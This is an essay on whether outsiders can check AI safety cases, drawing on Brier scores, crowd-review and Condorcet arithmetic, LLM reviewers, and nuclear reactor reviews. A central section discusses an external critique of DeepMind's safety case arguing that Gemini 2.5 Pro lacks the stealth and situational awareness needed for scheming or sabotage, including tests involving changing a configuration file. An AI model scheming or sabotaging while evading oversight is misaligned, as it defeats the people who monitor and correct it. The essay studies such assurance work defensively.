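Engineers have tried to make judgments of confidence repeatable by calculating them. An expert assigns a probability to each basic claim, and a formula combines these into a probability for the main claim. Rushby (2017) gave a practical reason to want such a measure. The aviation guideline DO-178C reduces its 71 objectives to 69, 62 or 26 for software whose failure would matter less. Meeting 26 objectives must provide less assurance than meeting 71, but nobody can say how much less without a measure of confidence.

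Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed the existing proposals, twelve by Rushby's count, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Researchers had supported their techniques with examples in which the calculation gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible results. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

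Other researchers have tried to fix these problems. *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* presents a method and applies it to scenarios in which earlier methods gave unrealistic values. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposed another method, which uses Fréchet bounds. These bounds limit the probability that several claims are all true, whatever the relationship between the claims. If the doubts about n claims are d₁, d₂, ..., dₙ, where each doubt is the probability that the claim is false, then the probability that all the claims are true is at least

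1 − (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ)

and at most 1 minus the largest single doubt. Suppose that an argument needs ten claims and an expert is 99 percent sure of each. The probability that all ten are true is then between 90 and 99 percent. If she is only 95 percent sure of each, the range is 50 to 95 percent.

Anyone can repeat this calculation and correct a mistake in it. But a small difference in the expert's opinion of each claim has turned a fairly strong argument into one that might be no more likely to be right than wrong. As with the inputs to CovidSim, a critic can show that these opinions affect the result but not that they are wrong.

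### Checking experts against what happens

Outsiders can judge an expert's reliability without knowing how she reaches her conclusions if there is a record of how often she has been right. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Outsiders can check this if the forecaster wrote down her forecasts beforehand and somebody recorded the outcomes. Such a record is a good answer to the complaint that expert judgment is untestable.

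One common measure is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose that two Anthropic employees had given Opus 4.6 a 2 percent and a 45 percent chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months, and that it turned out to be unable to. Their scores would be 0.0004 and 0.2025. After many such forecasts, the company would know whose judgment to trust. But both employees would have had to choose the same answer in the actual survey, so it gave Anthropic no way to tell them apart.

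The survey question would have been hard to score in any case, because it was about what the model could do with better tools and scaffolding. Somebody would have had to build these and test the model with them. Without that test, the model's failure to replace a researcher would not show that it couldn't do so with better tools and scaffolding.

The employees may not have scored well. As a reason for doubt, METR cited its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but their work had taken 19 percent longer. The trial used older tools and tested people's estimates of their own speed, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were wrong about Opus 4.6. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the most a model could do if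 they hadn't spent much time with it.

Catastrophes are much harder to use for scoring because there are so few of them. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year for each AI system in use, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. After 100 systems have run for a year without a catastrophe, the first expert can say that she expected this with a probability of

0.999^100 ≈ 0.905

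and the second that he expected it with a probability of

0.9999^100 ≈ 0.990

The quiet year favours the second expert by a factor of about 1.09. It would take more than 2,500 system-years without a catastrophe to favour him by a factor of ten, even if the systems and their risks stayed the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, so much of that record would cover systems that nobody uses any more. A single catastrophe would favour the first expert by a factor of about ten, but the purpose of a safety case is to avoid learning that way.

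Developers can collect outcomes faster by asking experts to forecast more common events, such as a model's score on a new test or how many times a monitor will catch it breaking a rule. Poor forecasts are a good reason to trust an expert less. But an expert who predicts these events well may still have no record of predicting whether a model with a given test score would cause a catastrophe.

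## Whether more reviewers would help

One outsider may miss a flaw that another would notice, so an obvious response to all these obstacles is to invite more people to look. A simple model gives an idea of how much this could achieve. Suppose that each of n reviewers notices a particular flaw with probability p, independently of the others. They all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so somebody notices it with probability

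1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 reviewers (n = 100) independently has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw (p = 0.02), the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 87 percent. The figures in this model are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI safety cases.

Now suppose 60 percent of the flaws in a safety case are impossible to see from the public material. A hundred reviewers can expect to find 87 percent of the remaining 40 percent, which is about 35 percent of all the flaws. Two hundred reviewers can expect to find 39 percent, and no number of reviewers can find more than 40 percent. To raise that limit, the company has to publish more or somebody has to reconstruct the missing facts from other sources.

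The model also assumes that the visible flaws are equally easy to notice. If half of them have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.02. But 100 reviewers will then find only about 49 percent of the visible flaws instead of 87 percent, because most of the extra reviewers find the easy flaws again.

The study by Greenwell and colleagues allows a rough estimate of p for fallacies. With the repeated inference counted once, reviewer A found 24 fallacies and reviewer B found 12. A found 5 of B's 12, or 42 percent. If A was equally good at finding the fallacies that B missed, the three arguments contained 24 / 0.42 ≈ 58 fallacies, of which the two reviewers together found 31. At p = 0.3, roughly the two reviewers' average, nine reviewers would find 96 percent. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some fallacies are hard for everyone to see, but it suggests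 that a few more careful readers can help a lot when the flaw is in the written argument.

However, careful reviewers are hard to find. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) notes that reviewing safety arguments by hand takes expensive expertise and often a lot of labour. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so many reviewers in a large crowd might read only the summary.

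### When reviewers have to agree

The formula counts a flaw as found once one reviewer notices it. That is enough if she can demonstrate the flaw to everyone else. If she can't, others have to decide whether she is right, and they might go by what most reviewers think.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when adding voters makes a majority more reliable. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

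The theorem requires voters to be competent, meaning that p is above one half. If p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 percent of the time. On a technical question, p could easily fall below one half if most readers share a mistaken intuition.

It also requires independence, which reviewers lose if they all rely on the same premise. Many readers of Anthropic's argument might accept, for example, that AI will automate AI research before other dangerous fields. Suppose this premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each reviewer judges the risk correctly 70 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent of the time if it is false. Each reviewer is then right 62 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 reviewers would be right about 99 percent of the time. But because they share the premise, most of them are wrong together when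 it is false. The majority is therefore right only about 80 percent of the time overall, and adding reviewers can't raise that figure.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging reviewers' estimates, which seemed the best hope for making expert judgment more reliable. If every estimate has the same error variance and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

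n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters. At 0.2, a hundred forecasters are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than five. Five independent opinions are still much better than one, so a developer would probably gain by collecting outside estimates, but it would get most of the benefit from the first twenty or so.

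Some members of a group can find the right answer without the group agreeing on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 AI models that answered multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A demonstration of the right answer would have let the group use whichever model had it, but without one, the correct models were often outnumbered.

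### The cost of mistaken objections

More reviewers also raise more mistaken objections, which somebody has to answer. Fifty of them take about 8 hours if the developer can dismiss each with a ten-minute test, but 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work, if each needs a day of argument.

The table extends the earlier example by assuming that every two reviewers produce one mistaken objection between them. All the figures are illustrative.

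| Reviewers | Chance that someone notices a visible flaw | Expected share of all flaws found | Hours spent if a test takes ten minutes | Hours spent if an argument takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 7% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50 | 64% | 25% | 4 | 200 |
| 100 | 87% | 35% | 8 | 400 |
| 200 | 98% | 39% | 17 | 800 |

Increasing the number of reviewers from 100 to 200 finds another 4 or 5 percent of the flaws. That is well worth 8 more hours of testing but might not be worth 400 more hours of argument. The number of mistaken objections grows in proportion to the number of reviewers, while each additional reviewer finds fewer new flaws.

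Mistaken reports can be a serious burden even where people can demonstrate bugs. The open-source project curl, whose code much other software uses to transfer data over the internet, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* that the project had to slow the flood of bad reports "in order not to drown". The vast majority of the AI-generated reports were nonsense, but the maintainers had to spend a lot of time finding that out.

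*curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The project still wanted reports from outsiders but no longer wanted to reward people for sending as many as possible. According to the website coclaw.pages.dev, the project returned in February to HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without restoring the payments. Few developers pay for objections to their safety cases, so they may attract less spam. But they would also find it harder to tell which objections are spam, because a vague doubt about an assumption doesn't come with a program they can run to check it.

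A developer could ask critics to explain their challenges more fully. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form on which a critic states the defeater, why it matters, and which part of the system and which conditions it applies to. They argue that nobody can properly evaluate or rebut a challenge without reasons, and that requiring reasons would discourage frivolous challenges. This seems sensible, but a language model can fill in the form in seconds, so the requirement may not discourage many of them.

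Experts may also disagree about which objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two experts had rated AI-generated defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider. The experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

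κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. At the low end, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 explanations of why a defeater mattered. That is 56 percent, and chance would have produced 57. Kappa is harsh in this case because both experts gave most explanations the top score, so chance agreement was high. Even so, a developer that employed either expert to screen objections would often have kept different ones.

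Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to do the rating, using the cases in which the two experts agreed. The software can therefore imitate the experts' shared judgment with little effort, but its ratings can't show that this judgment was right.

### Language models as reviewers

If there are too few human reviewers or they are too busy, AI systems could cheaply read every safety case in full. Researchers have mostly tested AI review on scientific papers, where the results are good and improving.

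Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. The model reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83 percent). When they planted 90 errors in papers of their own, GPT-5 found 60 percent of them.

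Google's Paper Assistant Tool does better on proofs by dividing a paper into segments, spending more computation on the hard ones, and then merging and checking the results. Its developers tested it on 29 errors in mathematics and computer science papers. They took the errors from the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which collects real mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found 26 of them, while a single call to the same model found 16.

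Most of these are errors that the finder can demonstrate, and Bianchi and colleagues deliberately excluded questions of judgment. The studies therefore suggest that AI could soon do much of the checking of calculations and proofs that was missing for years in the cases of Heartbleed and OAEP, but they provide less evidence about how well it could assess disputed premises.

Adding models helps less than the detection formula predicts, because the models tend to miss the same errors. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and had six models look for them. The last column of the table applies the formula to each system's own success rate.

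| Test | Best single system | All systems together | All together if they missed errors independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 71% | 93% | More than 99.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |

Pooling the systems was clearly worthwhile in both tests. But Nguyen and colleagues' six models together missed one error in six, while six reviewers whose misses were unrelated would have missed almost nothing. Litvak also ran the same models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors.

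All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. For example, he had deleted from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. This is a concern for safety cases, because a missing hazard is one of the most important kinds of flaw they can have. Newer models may catch more omissions, but running more copies of the same models probably won't help.

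Research on other tasks has found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts is worth about as much as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters.

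Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was necessarily error. But if one model misses a flaw in a safety case, twenty models could likewise miss it.

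AI reviewers also produce many comments that people have to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10 percent chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs raise the chance of finding it to 65 percent but leave the reader with about 100 issues. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments on the ten papers for about $3. Checking them at ten minutes each would take a person 117 hours. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong, and some may have identified real problems in the original papers.

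Votes by users of a public review tool gave Nguyen and colleagues some evidence about the quality of comments. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. Of the disliked comments, 39 percent were false alarms, 17 percent were trivial and 15 percent asked for unreasonable amounts of detail. Only one comment in forty received any vote, so the proportions among all comments could be quite different.

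There is less research on AI reviews of safety cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a study in which eight practitioners used a language model to suggest defeaters while they worked on assurance cases. They added about 32 percent of the suggestions to their cases, and only about 5 percent were beyond repair. About 30 percent of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23 percent only from the people, so each found doubts that the other had missed. Viger argued that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, since a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than unjustified confidence. That is true if the engineers have time to consider every suggestion, but otherwise a false defeater may take time they needed for a real one.

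Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, were more sceptical. They surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA and concluded that none had shown language models to be effective. In one test, a model completely identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But examples like this had appeared in papers before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data. Graydon and Lehman suggested giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters instead, and they wanted experiments on how well people supervise a model's output. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases and thought the models were useful assistants, but found that some of the models' comments were invented or too generic to help.

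### One reviewer with rare knowledge

A defender of crowd review could answer that one reviewer with rare knowledge may be enough, so averages and majorities don't matter much. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would recognise a certain flaw. A panel of five has about a 0.05 percent chance of including such a person if its members are no more likely than anyone else to have that knowledge. A crowd of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. A company could do better than chance by choosing specialists, but only if it knows which specialty it needs, and it usually doesn't when it has overlooked the hazard. An open invitation lets people with the right knowledge volunteer.

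Diversity can also matter more than average skill. Ten reviewers who each notice a different 10 percent of the flaws find all of them, while ten who notice the same 70 percent miss the rest. Litvak's results show a mild version of this. A commercial tool called Refine.ink found 57 of the errors, fewer than the best general model's 71, but it added more to that model's findings than any other system did. People and models also complement each other. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, people wrote 39 percent of the comments on a set of papers but 80 percent of the broad criticisms, such as complaints about novelty. If the same holds for safety cases, people may be better at asking whether the top claim covers the right harms, while models check the details.

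More reviewers can help find flaws that are visible in the public text, at least if they know something the earlier reviewers didn't. They are much less likely to help with undisclosed evidence, because a specialist who can't see a test result usually can't tell what is wrong with it.

When a claim rests on contested assumptions or expert judgment, a specialist may notice the problem and still fail to convince anyone. The cryptographers who broke the Swiss shuffle proof had rare knowledge, but they could turn it into files that other programmers could test. Suppose instead that a former intelligence officer says DeepMind is wrong about how much stealth is needed for sabotage, based on cases she can't discuss. She may be the only reviewer who is right. But a developer with fifty objections to answer will sensibly start with those it can test and leave hers until near the end.

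## Outsiders who found flaws in published safety arguments

In April 2026 six people used public documents to write and publish a critique of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their objections concerned doubtful premises, missing information and unrepresentative tests. If the argument against relying on crowds is right, outsiders should miss such flaws or fail to settle them, so the critique is a good test of that argument. Two older cases from nuclear power also include a record of what happened after the public commented, which the critique lacks.

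### The review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. DeepMind explained its top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. The group had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case.

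The team began by studying Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining assurance arguments. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impressions would influence the others. Next they checked the argument's scope and logic and wrote their own description of the system it might cover. They brainstormed ways such a system could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail. Some members weighed the test results while others searched for counterexamples and read the works DeepMind had cited. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

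The team's combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the later findings, and the more experienced members had noticed more. The team spent much of the remaining time developing these doubts and reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published. It thought that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

DeepMind's safety case left out a lot. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It did not describe the system either, so its claim might have covered only the language model, or also the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether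 the case had played any part in the decision to release the model. They listed 14 purposes it might have served, from supporting that decision to heading off regulation.

Some of DeepMind's evidence was weaker than its claims required. It cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. According to the reviewers, one of them, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness. DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and its diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

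They answered that claim with two counterexamples, neither of which depended on anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

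CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind wrote it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind might reject both, since its researchers had elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". Both disasters were also accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail badly, but not how much stealth deliberate sabotage would require.

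The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. They thought that either ability might be enough in some deployments. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, DeepMind's premise H → (S ∧ A) would then weaken to

H → (S ∨ A)

and DeepMind would have to show

¬S ∧ ¬A

or in words, that the model lacks both abilities and not just one of them. The reviewers recommended rewriting the argument in this way. The new version would be easier to attack, because an outsider who got the model to display either ability would refute it.

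### Demonstrations and judgments in the same review

The reviewers thought DeepMind's eleven awareness tasks amounted to about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its job without changing a configuration file. They thought only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at tasks like these, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

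To reach these verdicts, two members asked how strongly the results favoured each claim, much as in Keynes's measure of the weight of evidence. The team published no numbers because it considered the necessary probabilities "highly subjective" and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful. Another team could accept all their facts and call the support moderate instead of weak.

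One of the counter-cases raised a more general objection to testing a model from the outside. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. If a test can detect every failure, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion

tests without a failure. That is the same kind of obstacle as Weinberg's 8 billion mice. The arithmetic is easy to check, but whether an AI model used inside a company should meet such a standard is a matter of judgment.

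Most of the main findings combine something that any reader can confirm with something that remains open:

| Finding | What anyone can confirm | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" is undefined | The paper gives no threshold | Where the threshold should be |
| The system and its deployment are undescribed | The paper doesn't specify the tools, users or oversight | Whether these details would change the conclusion |
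| The citations are too weak | What the cited works argue | How much awareness scheming takes |
| People under ordinary oversight have caused great harm | The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital losses | Whether these count as severe harm, and what they imply about sabotage |
| The awareness tests are narrow | Nine of eleven tasks depend on a configuration file | How a model that fails them would behave in deployment |
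| The tests only weakly support the deployment claim | The scores | The word "weakly" |

The demonstrations in the middle column are repeatable, though none involves running a program. A reader who doubts that the paper lacks a definition of severe harm can search it for one. Outsiders can therefore demonstrate gaps in a written argument as well as wrong outputs from code. The reviewers could not demonstrate, and did not claim, that filling the gaps would make the conclusion false. They wrote that their counter-cases were not attempts to show that severe harm would occur.

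The review probably somewhat overstates what outsiders found. It lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already published. One of the ten new ones is that DeepMind set a pass threshold arbitrarily, but DeepMind had already called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. They held the case to the standard of a document that supports a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as a research exercise, some of the gaps matter less.

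The reviewers reported no reply from DeepMind to their findings and no change to the case. The case had already lapsed by April 2026, so DeepMind may have had nothing left to correct. The review is strong evidence that outsiders can find serious weaknesses, but it gives no evidence that a developer will act on them.

### A reactor study that the public could read

American regulators have a longer record of what happens after outsiders object. On 20 August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, sent out a draft of its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) for comment. The study estimated the probability and consequences of accidents at American nuclear plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT used event trees, which trace the possible results of an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. It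 concluded that reactor accidents posed a negligible risk to the public.

Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, and Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst, wrote one of the harshest responses for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club (The Harvard Crimson, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC*, 1974). They argued that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s was more than 400 times greater than the study predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission (1974) also had a task force from its own regulatory staff review the draft.

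A commissioned panel later looked back at the comments. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, listed the Environmental Protection Agency, the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and a study group of the American Physical Society among those who had responded. (The panel's chairman was the physicist Harold Lewis, a different Lewis from the one who examined the Swiss voting code.)

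The American Physical Society's role is unclear. Lewis (1975), in *Nuclear reactor safety*, described its study group, which he chaired, as a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers. Their *Report to the American Physical Society by the study group* examined reactor operation, safety research and the effects of accidents on public health. According to the FAS Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), the group found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents but urged a continuing major effort to make reactors safer. The group did not review WASH-1400, according to the summary that Physics Today reprinted. The society may have sent comments separately, which would explain why the 1978 panel counted it among the respondents.

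The final version of WASH-1400 came out in October 1975 with an appendix that answered comments on the draft. One critic, whose company had reviewed both versions, told the panel that 34 of the draft's 45 deficiencies remained, but his own breakdown lists 18 as adequately dealt with, which would leave 27. On either count, most remained. The panel quoted his figures without endorsing them and didn't study the draft itself, so they are only a rough guide to how much the comments changed the report.

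Some suggestions would have taken almost no effort to adopt. Reviewers had often asked the team to label the deaths in its summary charts "early fatalities", since the charts left out people who would die of cancer years later. The team didn't, and Lewis and colleagues called this an egregious case of failing to respond.

### What the 1978 panel could prove

The panel was created partly because of the commenters. By 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC later recounted that critics had objected both to the final report and to the study team's treatment of comments on the draft. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the relevant House committee, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. The NRC then appointed seven people, including past critics and past defenders of the study,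 who spent a year on the review.

Several of the errors they reported were ones that anybody could check. In response to comments about contaminated groundwater, the study team had written that a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second would dilute the radioactive strontium to well below the permitted concentration. That flow is about 32 billion litres a day. According to the study's own figures, more than 100 curies of strontium would enter the river each day, so the concentration would be at least

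100 / (32 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per litre

which was about ten times the limit. The team had made this mistake while answering its critics.

The panel found another slip in the calculation for earthquakes. The study assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail together before the core melted, but it didn't multiply by the number of possible pairs. A plant with ten such systems, for example, would have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The panel also objected to how the team defended its fault trees. The team cited 50 predicted failure rates that were within a factor of four of the observed rates, but didn't mention that these were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known failure rate.

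The panel sometimes refuted an assumption with facts about a real accident. During a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, several relief valves stopped working. WASH-1400 analysed the failures with a formula for random events, but the valves had stopped because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The panel pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

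Specialists studied the public report for years, but nobody could establish whether the study's overall estimate of the risk was too high or too low. The panel was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but couldn't determine by how much. Kendall and Moglewer had thought the risk was hundreds of times greater than the draft predicted. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the final figures were at most four times too low and most likely too high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded two major disagreements between the Environmental Protection Agency and the study team. They differed by a factor of 4 on delayed cancers and by a factor of 10 on the probability that one type of reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency.

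Lewis and Rasmussen may have come closer to agreeing on the uncertainty. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme, Lewis repeated that the team had greatly understated it and said he thought Rasmussen agreed. If he was right, criticism had brought the two sides together on an important question that no single calculation could settle. But this was Lewis's account of Rasmussen's view, and the agreement came only after a commissioned panel had spent a year on the study.

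The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the panel in *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), which the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls a partial rejection of WASH-1400. This is a much bigger result than the critics of DeepMind's case achieved. The same history maintains that the study later regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses behind the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The society represents people who work in the nuclear field, so it isn't neutral. But the panel had made a similar point before the accident, when it complained that the NRC gave too little attention to small coolant leaks and human errors, which WASH-1400 had identified as important sources of risk.

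### Why so few comments were useful

The panel blamed both sides for the poor quality of the public debate. It complained that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Responsible comments were hard to find among the rest, and some of the regulator's staff had developed what the panel called a siege mentality. Many people wanted to debate whether nuclear power was acceptable at all, which the panel thought drew effort away from the technical review. It also thought the study's wording had encouraged this debate by suggesting that the risks were acceptable.

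Good reviewers were scarce as well. Much of the country's expertise was inside the reactor industry, where people had reasons not to criticise the study. It had taken three years and millions of dollars, and the printed report was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Few other organisations had the resources for a thorough review, and many of the reviews were finished only after the final version had appeared.

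Human error was central to the study's estimates, but few people had commented on that part, which surprised the panel. None of the panel's members specialised in the subject. The experts they asked thought the team had done well with poor data, but the panel acknowledged that nobody had reviewed the work in substance. So this part of the study went largely unexamined for four years, although anyone could read and criticise it.

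### Seventy comments on a British reactor

Britain has tried to guarantee that people who comment on new nuclear reactor designs get an answer, a right that critics of AI safety cases don't have. Before building a new type of reactor there, a company can submit the design for Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine its safety, security and environmental effects. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, four designs completed the process between 2012 and 2022. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2023) says that the company must publish information about its design on a website, invite questions and comments, and respond to them. The regulators see the exchanges and can use them in their assessment.

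The public comments process for the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for a site in Essex, ran for nearly four years from November 2017. Bradwell B's *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends* reports that it attracted just over 70 responses, and that earlier assessments had received a similar number. People asked about topics including waste disposal, the effects of climate change and the management of the design. UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes* notes that some comments were outside the scope of the assessment, which didn't cover national nuclear policy or site selection.

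The Environment Agency also ran its own twelve-week consultation on its preliminary conclusions about the design, according to Bradwell B's *Environment Agency's public consultation on reactor design closes*. In an earlier consultation, on a French design, the agency said that relevant comments would help it decide whether to accept the design and that it would pass other issues to the appropriate public body. It later commissioned an independent evaluation, *Evaluation of consultation on GDA of Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR*, of its consultation on a Japanese design.

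It's hard to tell what the comments on the UK HPR1000 achieved, because the developers' announcement gives the number and subjects of the comments but no example of a change to the design. Comments can be useful without changing anything, for example if a good answer reassures the person who asked. The commenters may also have had little to add, because the regulators had their own specialists and access to more information. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2018) defines a category of commercially confidential information, which presumably limited what the public could read. Still, the low number of comments suggests that a right to an answer doesn't by itself attract many reviewers to a long technical document.

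### Outsiders, but mostly specialists

Barrett and colleagues show that crowds can find doubtful premises, missing information and unrepresentative tests. Kendall and Moglewer also show that outsiders can challenge a risk estimate years before anyone can test it, although their own estimate remained in dispute.

Cases in which outsiders settled such a dispute themselves are harder to find. The critics of WASH-1400 helped change the regulator's position without first proving that the report's risk figures were wrong. But they needed both a congressman who could pressure the agency and a panel that the agency had appointed, and even then the size of the risk remained unresolved.

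The successful critics mostly belonged to organised groups, had relevant training and spent months on the work, so these cases don't show that a larger crowd would have done better. One of DeepMind's six reviewers had helped to invent the method they used. An open invitation was valuable because it let such people take part without the developer choosing them. But the British process was open to everyone for years and attracted only about 70 responses.

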